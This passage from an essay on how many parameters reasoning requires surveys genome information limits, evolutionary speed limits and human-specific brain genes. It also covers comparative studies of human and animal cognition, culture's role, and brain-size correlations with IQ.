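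With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain has about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the receiving neuron for every synapse would be nearly 600,000 times as long as the genome. The genome instead encodes rules for growth, such as which types of cell connect, and the body applies them repeatedly. Experience then sets most of the details.

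A larger cortex is easy to encode genetically. Cortical neurons come from dividing cells in the embryo called progenitors. Cantlon and Piantadosi explain in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that the number of neurons depends on how many progenitors there are and how long they keep producing neurons. If every progenitor divides into two progenitors once more before neuron production starts, the final number of neurons doubles. People have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, which is little more than one such doubling. *Evolution of the human brain* adds that the extra cells in large primate brains mostly form additional vertical columns, which widen the cortex without making it much thicker.

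The psychologist Gary Marcus writes in *Behold the Talking Chimp* that the human and chimpanzee genomes differ in no more than about 1.5 percent of their letters. That is about 46 million letters, and roughly half of the changes happened in the human lineage. At two bits each, the human changes come to about 6 megabytes. Duplicated and deleted stretches of DNA add to this, but most of the differences probably don't affect the brain.

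### How much selection can add

The six million years since the split amount to roughly 250,000 generations. To estimate how much selection could have changed in that time, theorists treat selection as a process that adds information to a species. If each couple has four children and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the four have children themselves. At best, selection always picks the better half, which adds one bit of information per generation.

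The physicist Robert Worden turned this idea into a general limit in 1995 and defended it in a postscript in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022). He measures the information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. With N children per couple, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for all traits combined. Only part of this can go to the brain, because the total also covers the immune system, the gut and everything else. As an illustration, Worden assigns the brain a tenth of a bit per generation.

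At that rate, the human brain has gained about 25,000 bits (3 kilobytes) since the split. Animals have had brains for some 500 million years, which Worden counts as 100 million generations, so the same rate gives 10 million bits in total. He concludes that humans share about 99 percent of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain has more circuits rather than different ones.

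The computer scientist David MacKay calculated a much higher limit. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation, as in Worden's theory. With sex, each child receives a new mixture of its parents' bits, so some children have many more good bits than either parent. In a random population, the number of good bits typically varies by about √G/2. Selecting the top half raises the average by a large fraction of that, and the next mixing restores the variation. The population therefore gains on the order of √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 for a genome of 10⁸ bits.

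At 10,000 bits per generation, 250,000 generations would give 2.5 billion bits, 25 times as many as the genome in this example contains. In the model, the gains shrink as good bits become common, and the population would run out of bad bits within tens of thousands of generations. The total cannot exceed the genome's 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

Worden considers MacKay's assumption that fitness is a simple sum absurd. Many enzymes work in chains, and if one enzyme fails, the whole chain fails. The same is true of a circuit that needs several kinds of cell to connect correctly. In his example of how slow evolution should be, a new ability needs 40 bits and develops in ten stages of 4 bits each, and each stage raises fitness by 2 percent. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right combination by chance, and it takes about 130 generations for half the population to have it.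 All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation.

This example assumes the stages happen one after another. In a sexual population, hundreds of helpful variants in different genes can spread at the same time, which is where MacKay's gain comes from. The gain doesn't require the variants' effects on fitness to simply add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated a sexual population in which each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01, and a little selection still maintained a lot of information. Each of 1,000 sites held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits. Worden's objection is stronger for changes that are useless until several parts are in place.

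Hledík and colleagues also proved a more general limit. They define information by how much selection changes the probable outcome of evolution, compared with chance alone. In a sexual population of N members, the gain per generation is at most 2N times the "cost of selection", which reflects how unequally the members reproduce. With a population of 10,000 and a modest cost of selection of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, or 150 million bits (about 19 megabytes) over 250,000 generations.

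The gap between this and Worden's limit comes largely from the strength of selection. If only the carriers of one new variant reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation, but this takes a very large amount of selection for the information gained. Weak selection on each of many variants can gain up to N times as much information with the same total amount of selection. Earlier theorists missed this because they assumed conditions in which chance plays no part.

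| Limit | Bits per generation | Total over 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, brain only, using the rate in his illustration | 0.1 | 3 kilobytes |
| Worden, whole body, four children per couple | 1 | 31 kilobytes |
| MacKay, genome of 10⁸ bits | about 10,000 at first | at most 12.5 megabytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, whole body | 600 | 19 megabytes |

These are maximums, and the highest is several thousand times the lowest. Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution has come near their maximum, because some selection is strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions can reverse earlier gains. Their total is also about three times the 6 megabytes of single-letter changes on the human side. But Worden's limit is probably too strict. Yudkowsky relied on it in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) and later added a note that simulations did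 not match it. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, which summarizes the dispute, suggests that Worden's result may need more conditions or may be wrong.

Even the highest total is far too small to hold what an adult has learned. But a short program can train a large neural network, and changing one line can determine whether the network learns at all. Similarly, 3 kilobytes could include an important change to the brain's learning rule, so Worden's conclusion that selection mainly added more of the same circuits does not follow. The limits make it unlikely that many elaborate new circuits evolved in the human line, but they cannot exclude a few small changes with large effects.

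Worden also uses his theory to reject the idea that a key ability for language arose in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. He assumes that the ability needed 24 bits of new design and that about 2¹³ people were alive. The chance that at least one of them had it by luck is then about 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹, or 1 in 2,000. This is far above the one-in-a-billion threshold below which he says an account can safely be dismissed. His argument would work only if the ability needed at least about 43 bits.

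### Genes that changed in the human line

Geneticists have identified some of the changes. Several involve duplicated genes, where an error in copying DNA leaves an extra copy of a gene that can evolve separately. To test what such a gene does, researchers add it to an animal that lacks it or remove it from human cells. Many use organoids, pea-sized pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

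*ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. A later change of a single DNA letter altered its protein and gave the gene its effect on the brain. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues activated it in the brains of mouse embryos. The number of progenitors rose, and the normally smooth mouse cortex sometimes formed folds. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys with an almost smooth cortex. By late pregnancy, the fetuses had a larger, folded cortex with more neurons in its upper layers. The researchers ended the experiment before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

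In 2022 Jan Fischer and colleagues added the gene to chimpanzee organoids, which doubled the number of progenitors most important for enlarging the cortex. When they blocked the gene in human organoids, the number of these cells fell to the chimpanzee level.

*NOTCH2NL* is a group of human genes that delay when progenitors turn into neurons. This delay lets progenitors divide more times and so produce more neurons. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only nonfunctional versions, and the human version seems to have become functional three to four million years ago. In 2018, Ian Fiddes and colleagues deleted the genes from human organoids, and neurons formed too early and the organoids were smaller. Also in 2018, Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues found that adding one of the genes to human progenitors made them multiply more and eventually produce more neurons.

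Brains can become larger without a new gene. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that controls when and where a gene is active. The human version of an enhancer called HARE5 differs from the chimpanzee version by only 16 letters, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Only a few genes separate human and animal intelligence*. J. Lomax Boyd and colleagues at Duke University put each version into mouse embryos. The human version was much more active, and the mice that carried it developed brains about 12 percent larger.

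*SRGAP2C*, which arose about 2.4 million years ago, affects connections instead of cell numbers. It blocks the gene it was copied from, which slows the development of dendritic spines. In 2012, Cécile Charrier, Franck Polleux and colleagues found that mouse neurons with *SRGAP2C* took longer to mature and grew more spines, as human neurons do. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported on mice bred to have the gene in their cortical neurons. These neurons received more connections from other parts of the cortex, and the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

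HARE5 is one of the human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that stayed almost the same in other mammals but changed quickly in humans. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) reports that these regions changed about ten times faster than expected. Yin Shen's group at UCSF tested many of them in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cells. The human versions made neurons grow several projections, and chimpanzee neurons given the human versions also grew more projections, according to Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*.

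Only *ARHGAP11B*, *NOTCH2NL* and HARE5 support the idea that the brain grew simply by adding cells. Even *ARHGAP11B* may have changed the cortex's proportions, since many of the extra neurons were in the upper layers, which mostly connect one part of the cortex to another. *SRGAP2C* and the other accelerated regions suggest that wiring changed too. But if *SRGAP2C* mainly gives each neuron more synapses, it would also add capacity by increasing the brain's parameter count.

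None of these experiments tested reasoning, and learning textures faster, as a mouse did, is very different from following a proof. The genes' ages also do not closely match the timing of skull growth. *ARHGAP11B* existed about three million years before brains began to grow much, although its crucial single-letter change may be younger. Neanderthals also had all three duplicated genes, so the genes cannot explain any difference in reasoning between Neanderthals and modern humans.

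### Does fast evolution mean a poor design?

Some of these changes look like crude solutions. *NOTCH2NL* lies in a part of the genome where repeated sequences often cause copying errors, and people who lose or gain a piece of that part can have an abnormally small or large head. UCSF also suggests that the fast-changing regions may have made humans prone to brain disorders that other animals do not have. Longer selection might have produced the same benefits with fewer risks. However, a brain can be prone to developmental disorders without using more synapses than it needs.

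Selection may not have favoured large brains for their own sake. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains evolve to be larger because brain size is genetically linked to the number of ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg, which affects fertility. This link arises only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and knowledge that accumulates over generations. If real brains expanded for this reason, we have less reason to expect every added neuron to improve reasoning. However, the model's fit to the fossils does not prove that brains evolved this way.

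Physical limits also restricted which brain designs could evolve. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, the neck has to carry the skull, and the brain uses about a fifth of an adult's resting energy and an even larger share of a young child's. Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, so distant parts of a large brain take longer to communicate. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick argued in 1995 that such constraints leave the human brain at or near the limit of its capability. *Evolution of the human brain* puts the limit higher, at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the brain's present size. Birth and food supply don't limit machines, so they could use designs that could not have evolved.

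But these limits are also the best reason to doubt that the brain is wasteful. A hominin with a larger brain than it needed had to find more food and faced a more dangerous birth for no benefit. If a small change in wiring could have provided the same abilities with half the tissue, selection would have strongly favoured it. *Evolution of the human brain* describes the folding of the cortex as an efficient design, since it keeps connections short and makes the brain smaller and faster.

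Reasoning may also depend mostly on mechanisms far older than humans. Animals were learning from experience hundreds of millions of years before anyone did mathematics. Selection had all that time to improve how they learned, and some evidence suggests it left little to improve. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* reports that Chung-I Wu and colleagues found that genes active in the human brain have evolved more slowly since the split from chimpanzees. It suggests that the brain's complexity may be the reason, since most changes to a working part of a complicated system do harm.

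This creates a problem for the argument from speed. If human reasoning came from enlarging an ape's brain, as premise 4 says, it uses an old and well-tested learning system, and the short time since the split matters much less. If it came from a new mechanism, that mechanism may well be crude, but then premise 4 is wrong. One could still argue that selection tuned the old system for other work, such as seeing, moving and finding food, so it may be excellent at those tasks but clumsy at following a proof. That is plausible, but it relies on what the brain evolved to do rather than on how quickly it grew.

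Efficiency also depends on what selection was reducing. Selection acts on the energy and space a brain uses, not on the number of synapses as such. Much of the energy goes into sending signals, so a brain that uses little energy might still have many synapses, each active only rarely. Neurons do fire rarely, as Carlsmith's estimates assume. A computer can reuse its weights, and its designers often want to limit their number because memory is expensive. Selection could therefore have made the brain very good at reasoning on 20 watts while giving it many more synapses than a machine would need parameters.

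## Whether human reasoning came from more capacity, a new ability or culture

Fossils and genes show that the human brain grew and that some of its wiring probably changed, but they don't show which of these changes made higher reasoning possible. Psychologists have tried to find out by giving people and animals the same problems. Some conclude that people have the same mental mechanisms as other primates, only with more capacity. Others think humans evolved an ability that no other animal has. Others think culture mattered most, because people learn most of what they know from one another.

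Which of these explanations is right affects how far the brain limits the number of parameters needed for reasoning. If capacity made the difference, size matters a great deal. A new ability might also work in a much smaller brain. If people can reason only with the help of culture, we may need to count more than the parameters of one brain.

### More capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its systems per unit of time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which explain human thought by one inborn skill, such as grammar or understanding other minds. They object that a skill that explains language is unlikely to explain mathematics or toolmaking as well.

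If their theory is right, other animals should have some success in every area of thought that people have called uniquely human, but do worse than people even on simple tests of learning and memory. A small increase in capacity should also sometimes make a new kind of thinking possible.

Animals have partial success. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three and four learned all three stages. Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool, though animals rarely use one tool to make another. These findings fit the theory, but they are weak evidence because an animal might solve the easy version of a problem differently from a person.

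The differences on simple tests are large. The table gives some of the results that Cantlon and Piantadosi collected.

| Task | People | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the odd one out of three objects: trials needed to get 90 percent right | 203 at ages 3 to 5, 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208, monkeys 3,508; cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 |
| Telling short sequences apart | Nearly 100 percent right after 10 trials | Pigeons 95 percent after 300 trials; rats needed thousands to do better than chance |
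| Remembering new pictures | More than 2,500 in five hours | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years |
| Keeping track of cards in a matching-pairs game | 12 cards | Chimpanzees and macaques fewer than 4 |

These tasks use arbitrary objects and pictures, so a special skill for language or social life should not help people much. But people have years of practice at games and puzzles, so the true gap in capacity may be smaller than the measured one. Practice helps apes too. In one experiment, chimpanzees trained for a year to watch numerals flash on a screen and then touch their positions in order. With five numerals, they were generally within the human range. With six, they scored 65 percent, compared with 80 percent for people.

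A small increase in memory could produce a new kind of thinking by letting an animal notice patterns it would otherwise miss. Suppose a light flashes red, green, red, green, which we can write as ABAB. An animal that can hold only three flashes in mind has room for ABA or BAB, and neither contains a repeated pair. With long practice it could learn that green follows red, but this habit would be useless with new colours. An animal that can hold four flashes can compare the first AB with the second and notice the repetition. It can then recognize the same pattern in two new colours, CDCD.

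Cantlon and Piantadosi explored this idea with a program that searches for the shortest rule that reproduces a sequence. A rule is useful only if it is shorter than the sequence, because otherwise the learner may as well memorize the sequence. In a rough version of this count, each operation, letter and number in a rule is one unit. The rule for ABAB is "pair A with B and repeat twice", which takes five units (pair, A, B, repeat, 2) to describe four letters. The rule for ABABAB also takes five units, but it describes six letters. They found that rules were generally no shorter than their sequences until the learner could hold more than four or five items in memory, so even an ideal learner with less memory would find little structure in the world.

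The program came with operations such as repeating, reversing and pairing, so it shows that a learner that can already build rules needs enough memory to use that skill. The disagreement with the rival theory is over whether other animals can build such rules at all.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about computers. A pattern is "regular" if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize it in inputs of any length. "Any number of As followed by the same number of Bs" is not regular, because the machine has to keep a count that can grow without limit. According to the theorem, a machine whose memory grows with the input length n, but more slowly than log(log n), can still recognize only regular patterns. Since log₂(log₂ n) is only about 5 for an input of a billion symbols, a tiny amount of memory can determine whether a machine is limited to regular patterns. This is an analogy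 rather than evidence about brains, because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length and every brain has a fixed size.

Being able to hold four items in memory can't be enough by itself for human reasoning, since the trained chimpanzees handled five numerals and still don't do mathematics. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that reasoning also requires holding the items for long enough, and they report that monkeys' memories fade about three times as fast as people's. But they admit that capacity is hard to measure directly, which makes it easy to attribute any failure to too little capacity.

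Of the three explanations, more capacity fits premise 4 best. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the extra capacity to a greater density of neurons in the cortex, but the cell counts support only a greater number of neurons. If more neurons alone produced reasoning, a primate brain would need to be close to human size to reason.

The minimum for machines could still be much lower, because this kind of capacity is different from parameter count. A brain may need a great many neurons to hold one more item in mind, while a cheap computer can hold millions of items without any trained parameters. To the extent that apes fail for lack of short-term memory, engineers can supply what is missing with almost no extra parameters. Long-term knowledge would still take up parameters.

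### A new ability

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, take the opposite view. They accept that many animals learn relations they can see, such as which of two objects is larger, but argue that only people reason about relations between relations. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think this ability underlies human logic, language and thinking about causes and other minds. They also think it depends on a new system for representing the world, which evolution added to the brain we inherited from apes.

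Psychologists often use a matching task to test whether animals can compare relations. The animal sees a sample such as AA and has to choose BB rather than CD. If the sample is EF, it has to choose GH rather than JJ. Chimpanzees, baboons and even pigeons have passed versions of this test. Penn and colleagues argue that passing doesn't show that an animal compares relations, because it can pass by judging only how varied each set looks and choosing the one that matches the sample.

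In a 2001 experiment, Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people to match sets of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. One measure of a set's variety is entropy, which is 0 when the icons are all alike and log₂ of their number when they all differ. Sixteen different icons therefore have an entropy of 4 bits, while two have only 1 bit. When the researchers reduced the sample to two icons, the baboons did as well as before if the icons were alike but fell to chance if they differed. The people's performance hardly changed.

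We should expect this if the baboons were judging variety, though the study had only two baboons. Some apes pass with just two icons, which Penn and colleagues attribute to a finer sensitivity to the same cue. That is possible, but they could explain any success this way, so the task can't settle the question.

Another group of baboons learned to tell identical objects from different ones and to sort objects into food and non-food. When they then had to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category, they needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80 percent of new pairs right. Penn and colleagues conclude that animals don't recognize what "same" in one task has in common with "same" in another.

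The best evidence against them came from Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". In 1981 researchers reported that she understood analogies such as padlock is to key as tin can is to can opener. She also completed analogies between geometric shapes, but later tests suggested that she was only counting the features that changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, because each involved two changes. When Penn and colleagues wrote, nobody had repeated the experiment that used household objects, and Sarah already knew those objects well.

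### Symbols and training

Several researchers who replied to Penn and colleagues accepted the gap but questioned its cause. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that people have an extraordinary inborn capacity for relations, but consider language and other symbols for expressing relations equally important. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan asks whether these external symbols produced the gap. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) points out that nobody yet knows which experiences prepare children for relational thought, and suggests that animals might do better with the same experiences.

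Some of the evidence supports these replies. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that children under four succeed at comparing relations only when they have words for those relations, and that chimpanzees learn such comparisons more easily if they have symbols for "same" and "different". Crows also pass some matching tasks. When adults have to remember something else at the same time, they start to choose analogies by the objects in them instead of the relations. This suggests that relational reasoning uses a lot of working memory, as the capacity theory implies, but it doesn't rule out a new ability, which could also need memory.

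### Memory for order

A more specific proposal is that people remember sequences differently from other animals. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collects 108 experiments in which 14 species of birds and mammals learned to tell sequences of lights or sounds apart. Pigeons learned to distinguish BAB from AAA almost perfectly in about 300 trials, but in 2,000 trials they made hardly any progress in distinguishing BAB from AAB, which also ends in AB. Another task required responding to AB but not to AA, BB or BA. Pigeons reached 85 percent after 1,000 trials with each sequence, while people exceeded 95 percent within 25.

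Ghirlanda and colleagues explain this with a model in which an animal does not store the order of events at all. Each stimulus leaves a trace, m, which rises towards 1 while the stimulus is present and fades towards 0 when it is absent:

- present: dm/dt = r_up(1 − m)
- absent: dm/dt = −r_down m

When the sequence ends, all the animal has left is the strength of each trace. Two sequences are hard to tell apart if they leave similar traces. Suppose, for illustration, that each stimulus moves its own trace halfway to 1 and lets the other fade to a quarter of its strength. The traces at the end are then:

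| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

An animal with such a memory should find AB hardest to distinguish from BB, easier from BA and easiest from AA. Real animals show the same pattern, and across 68 sets of data the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percent. People find all three about equally easy to distinguish from AB. Planning, language and arithmetic all depend on order (3 − 5 is not 5 − 3), so if animals can't store order accurately, that could explain much of the difference between their reasoning and ours.

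Great apes have done no better so far. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) gave bonobos the task with AB, and the bonobos had not learned it after 2,400 trials. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) object that such tasks are artificial. An animal may not realize it should attend to order, while people have encountered sequences all their lives.

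In their version, an experimenter dropped two items into an upright tube. If a paper towel went in first, it stopped the reward from falling out of reach, so the order mattered for a physical reason. Children got 78 percent of these trials right. When the link between order and reward was arbitrary, they got 52 percent right, which is close to guessing. Children did not do as well without the physical reason until age 11. One chimpanzee learned the physical version after 324 trials.

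In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied that the monkeys never got past the training and that no chimpanzee succeeded within the planned 300 trials. The children's results suggest that earlier experiments partly measured whether participants understood the task. But a large gap remained even when the task made more sense, and one successful chimpanzee is little evidence that apes remember order as people do.

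Animals may also be good at handling sequences outside such tests. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) argues that mammals and birds run mental simulations of events, so any limit on their memory for sequences must apply more narrowly than its proponents think. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe cells in a rat's hippocampus that replay the route it has just taken through a maze and also play through other routes.

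### How small a reasoner with the new ability could be

A memory that records order can be very small. Ghirlanda and colleagues illustrate the alternative to fading traces with a four-bit memory, which records whether A and B each occurred in the first position and in the second. Applying rules to symbols does not take a large system either. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved dozens of theorems of logic without any trained parameters. Penn and colleagues model their account of human thought on Newell's later idea of a "physical symbol system".

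If human reasoning came from an ability of this kind, premise 4 is wrong. But the conclusion that fewer parameters would be enough becomes more plausible, because an ape-sized brain with the new ability might be able to reason.

However, the Logic Theorist could work only on problems that people had already put into symbols. Someone who compares a nest to a doghouse first has to know what each is for. That knowledge may take up far more of the brain than the comparison does. If so, a small reasoner could follow rules but would have little to apply them to.

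### Culture

Culture could make reasoning possible without much change in what an individual brain can do. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the idea that people's main inborn advantage over other apes is their skill at learning from others, and that they acquire most of their other advantages through it. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school.

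The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward while cups changed places, involved space, quantities and causes. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, communicate with a person, or work out what someone was looking at or trying to do. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

| Average percent correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
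|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall. Only 23 percent of the children managed to use a stick to reach a reward, compared with 74 percent of the chimpanzees. A child of that age has a brain more than twice as heavy as an adult chimpanzee's, so a larger brain does not automatically bring better physical reasoning. But the child's brain is still immature, and the advantage of a larger brain may appear later.

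Social learning, tested in only three trials, accounts for much of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks. Without it, the average difference would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human specialty may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

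*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) argues that such studies can't separate the effects of species from those of upbringing. The apes were 3 to 21 years old and took the tests in cages. The children had always lived in human families, where adults point at things and hand them over every day. In an earlier study of pointing, Leavens found that two apes raised among people did about as well as the children.

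Herrmann and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism. The apes lived in close contact with people and were bolder than the children with new objects and strangers, so shyness does not explain their low scores. General problems with the test conditions should have lowered their scores on the physical tasks as well as the social ones. But a lack of experience with human gestures would mainly affect the social tasks, where the apes fell behind the children.

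Later results raise doubts about what the tests measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys' scores were largely similar to the apes'. Chimpanzees, whose brains are much larger, beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a version given to 37 parrots. The parrots often did no better than chance but still matched the chimpanzees on the social tasks. Either brain size matters little for these skills, or the tasks are not sensitive enough to detect its effect in animals. The parrots' results make the second explanation more likely, at least for the social tasks.

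### What people inherit from other people

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* summarizes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's broader case for culture. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia often could not find food or make suitable clothes, even though local people had lived there for thousands of years. The explorers had human brains but lacked the knowledge that earlier generations of locals had built up and passed on. Henrich also cites studies of Pacific islands in which larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. He argues that more people, in closer contact, accumulate useful ideas faster.

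The comparison between islands is weaker evidence than the cases of explorers, because large islands may differ from small ones in other ways, such as resources. Both examples also concern know-how more than reasoning, since an explorer who didn't know how to find food in the Arctic might still have been able to follow a proof.

Laland and Seed write that children quickly learn to use tools by watching others. But when children have to make a tool, such as a hook from a piece of wire, they don't seem to outperform other animals that use tools flexibly until they are eight or nine. A crow has also made a hook from wire. They also write that adults often have a poor understanding of why even simple tools work. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, exact number concepts depend on having words for numbers, so even this part of mathematics is not universal among people.

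Culture seems to need a learner with enough capacity, or a suitable new ability, to absorb it. In one study, a child and a bonobo received similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of tests around the age of two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood the difference between putting water in the Coke and Coke in the water, but struggled with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly." If culture were all that apes lacked, the bonobo should have developed much as the child did, though the study compared only one pair.

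The three explanations can therefore all be true. Laland and Seed conclude that no single trait explains human thought and that its strength comes from abilities that reinforce one another. Language, for example, reduces how much people have to hold in memory, because someone who knows the word "hundred" does not have to think of ten tens each time.

### Counting books and other people

A mathematician relies on notation and theorems that took many people centuries to develop. The real reasoning system may therefore be a society, and 10¹⁴ synapses may be too low an upper bound.

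The number of synapses is not too low as an upper limit on the parameters needed to reason with what a person has already learned. Someone can work through a ten-step proof alone in an empty room. Anything they use from other people's work is already stored in their brain, so the synapse count includes it.

Adding books changes the total very little. The text of a book is roughly a megabyte, so a library of a thousand books holds about a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. At three bits per parameter, that equals about 2.7 billion parameters, less than 0.01 percent of 10¹⁴. A notebook adds even less, although it can greatly help someone who can hold only a few items in mind.

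Other people add much more. If a thousand scientists can solve a problem only by working together, their brains set an upper bound of 10¹⁷ parameters for solving it, compared with 10¹⁴ for one brain. This bound is generous, because the scientists know many of the same things. One person can follow a proof or plan an experiment, so the bound for those tasks is still 10¹⁴.

No known person has learned to reason without culture. Penn and colleagues quote two psychologists who suggested that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much as other apes do. They believe that culture doesn't fully explain the difference between human and ape minds, but nobody can ethically do the experiment. The brain therefore shows that about 10¹⁴ parameters are enough to learn reasoning from a society that already has it. A language model trained on human writing has the same kind of help.

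A system that had to invent mathematics, writing and logic from nothing might need far more parameters than one brain has synapses. Humans are the only known example, and it took perhaps 100 billion people over the whole of human history, with about 10²⁵ synapses in total. So the human brain still sets an upper bound for a single reasoner, but only for one that can learn from others.

Culture may also be a reason to think the bound is loose. Henrich believes that the human brain tripled in size because people needed to acquire, store and organize cultural information. If so, much of the added tissue may serve knowledge instead of reasoning, and a machine that could look facts up might do without it. But the amount of information seems small. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite estimates of 12.5 million bits (about 1.6 megabytes) for everything an adult knows of a language and a billion bits (125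 megabytes) for a person's whole memory. The larger figure is 1/800 of Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes, and would fit into about 330 million parameters at three bits each. If these estimates are even roughly right, storing culture can't take up most of the brain's synapses, though learning it might.

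## What small and damaged human brains show about the minimum

The upper bound of 10¹⁴ parameters comes from an average, healthy adult brain. If people with much less brain tissue can reason normally, the bound falls to the number of parameters in their brains, regardless of how the brain evolved. To support the view that the brain is wasteful, Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also cites the weak relation between brain size and intelligence, children who do well after losing half of the brain, and people with hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid inside the brain.

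### Brain volume and test scores

In 1991, an early MRI study reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in 20 men. A correlation of 0 means that one measurement doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other exactly. Larger samples have since produced much lower figures. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with a total of 26,764 people. Among healthy people the correlation was 0.24, so brain volume accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

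Correcting for samples with an unusually narrow or wide range of scores raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.29. Across 432 defensible combinations of studies and methods, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Even 0.24 may be slightly too high, because researchers seem to have been more likely to publish strong results.

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided that bias by registering their analysis in advance. Using scans of 13,608 British adults, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores after adjusting for age, sex, height, social background and ancestry. But their intelligence test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and people's scores varied a good deal from one occasion to the next, which makes any correlation look weaker. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests from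 the same database and found a correlation of 0.276 in 18,426 people, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

A correlation between brain size and intelligence does not show that larger brains make people more intelligent, since good childhood nutrition, for example, might increase both. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared siblings, who usually grow up in the same home. Among 1,022 people, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher on intelligence tests, with a correlation of 0.18 within families.

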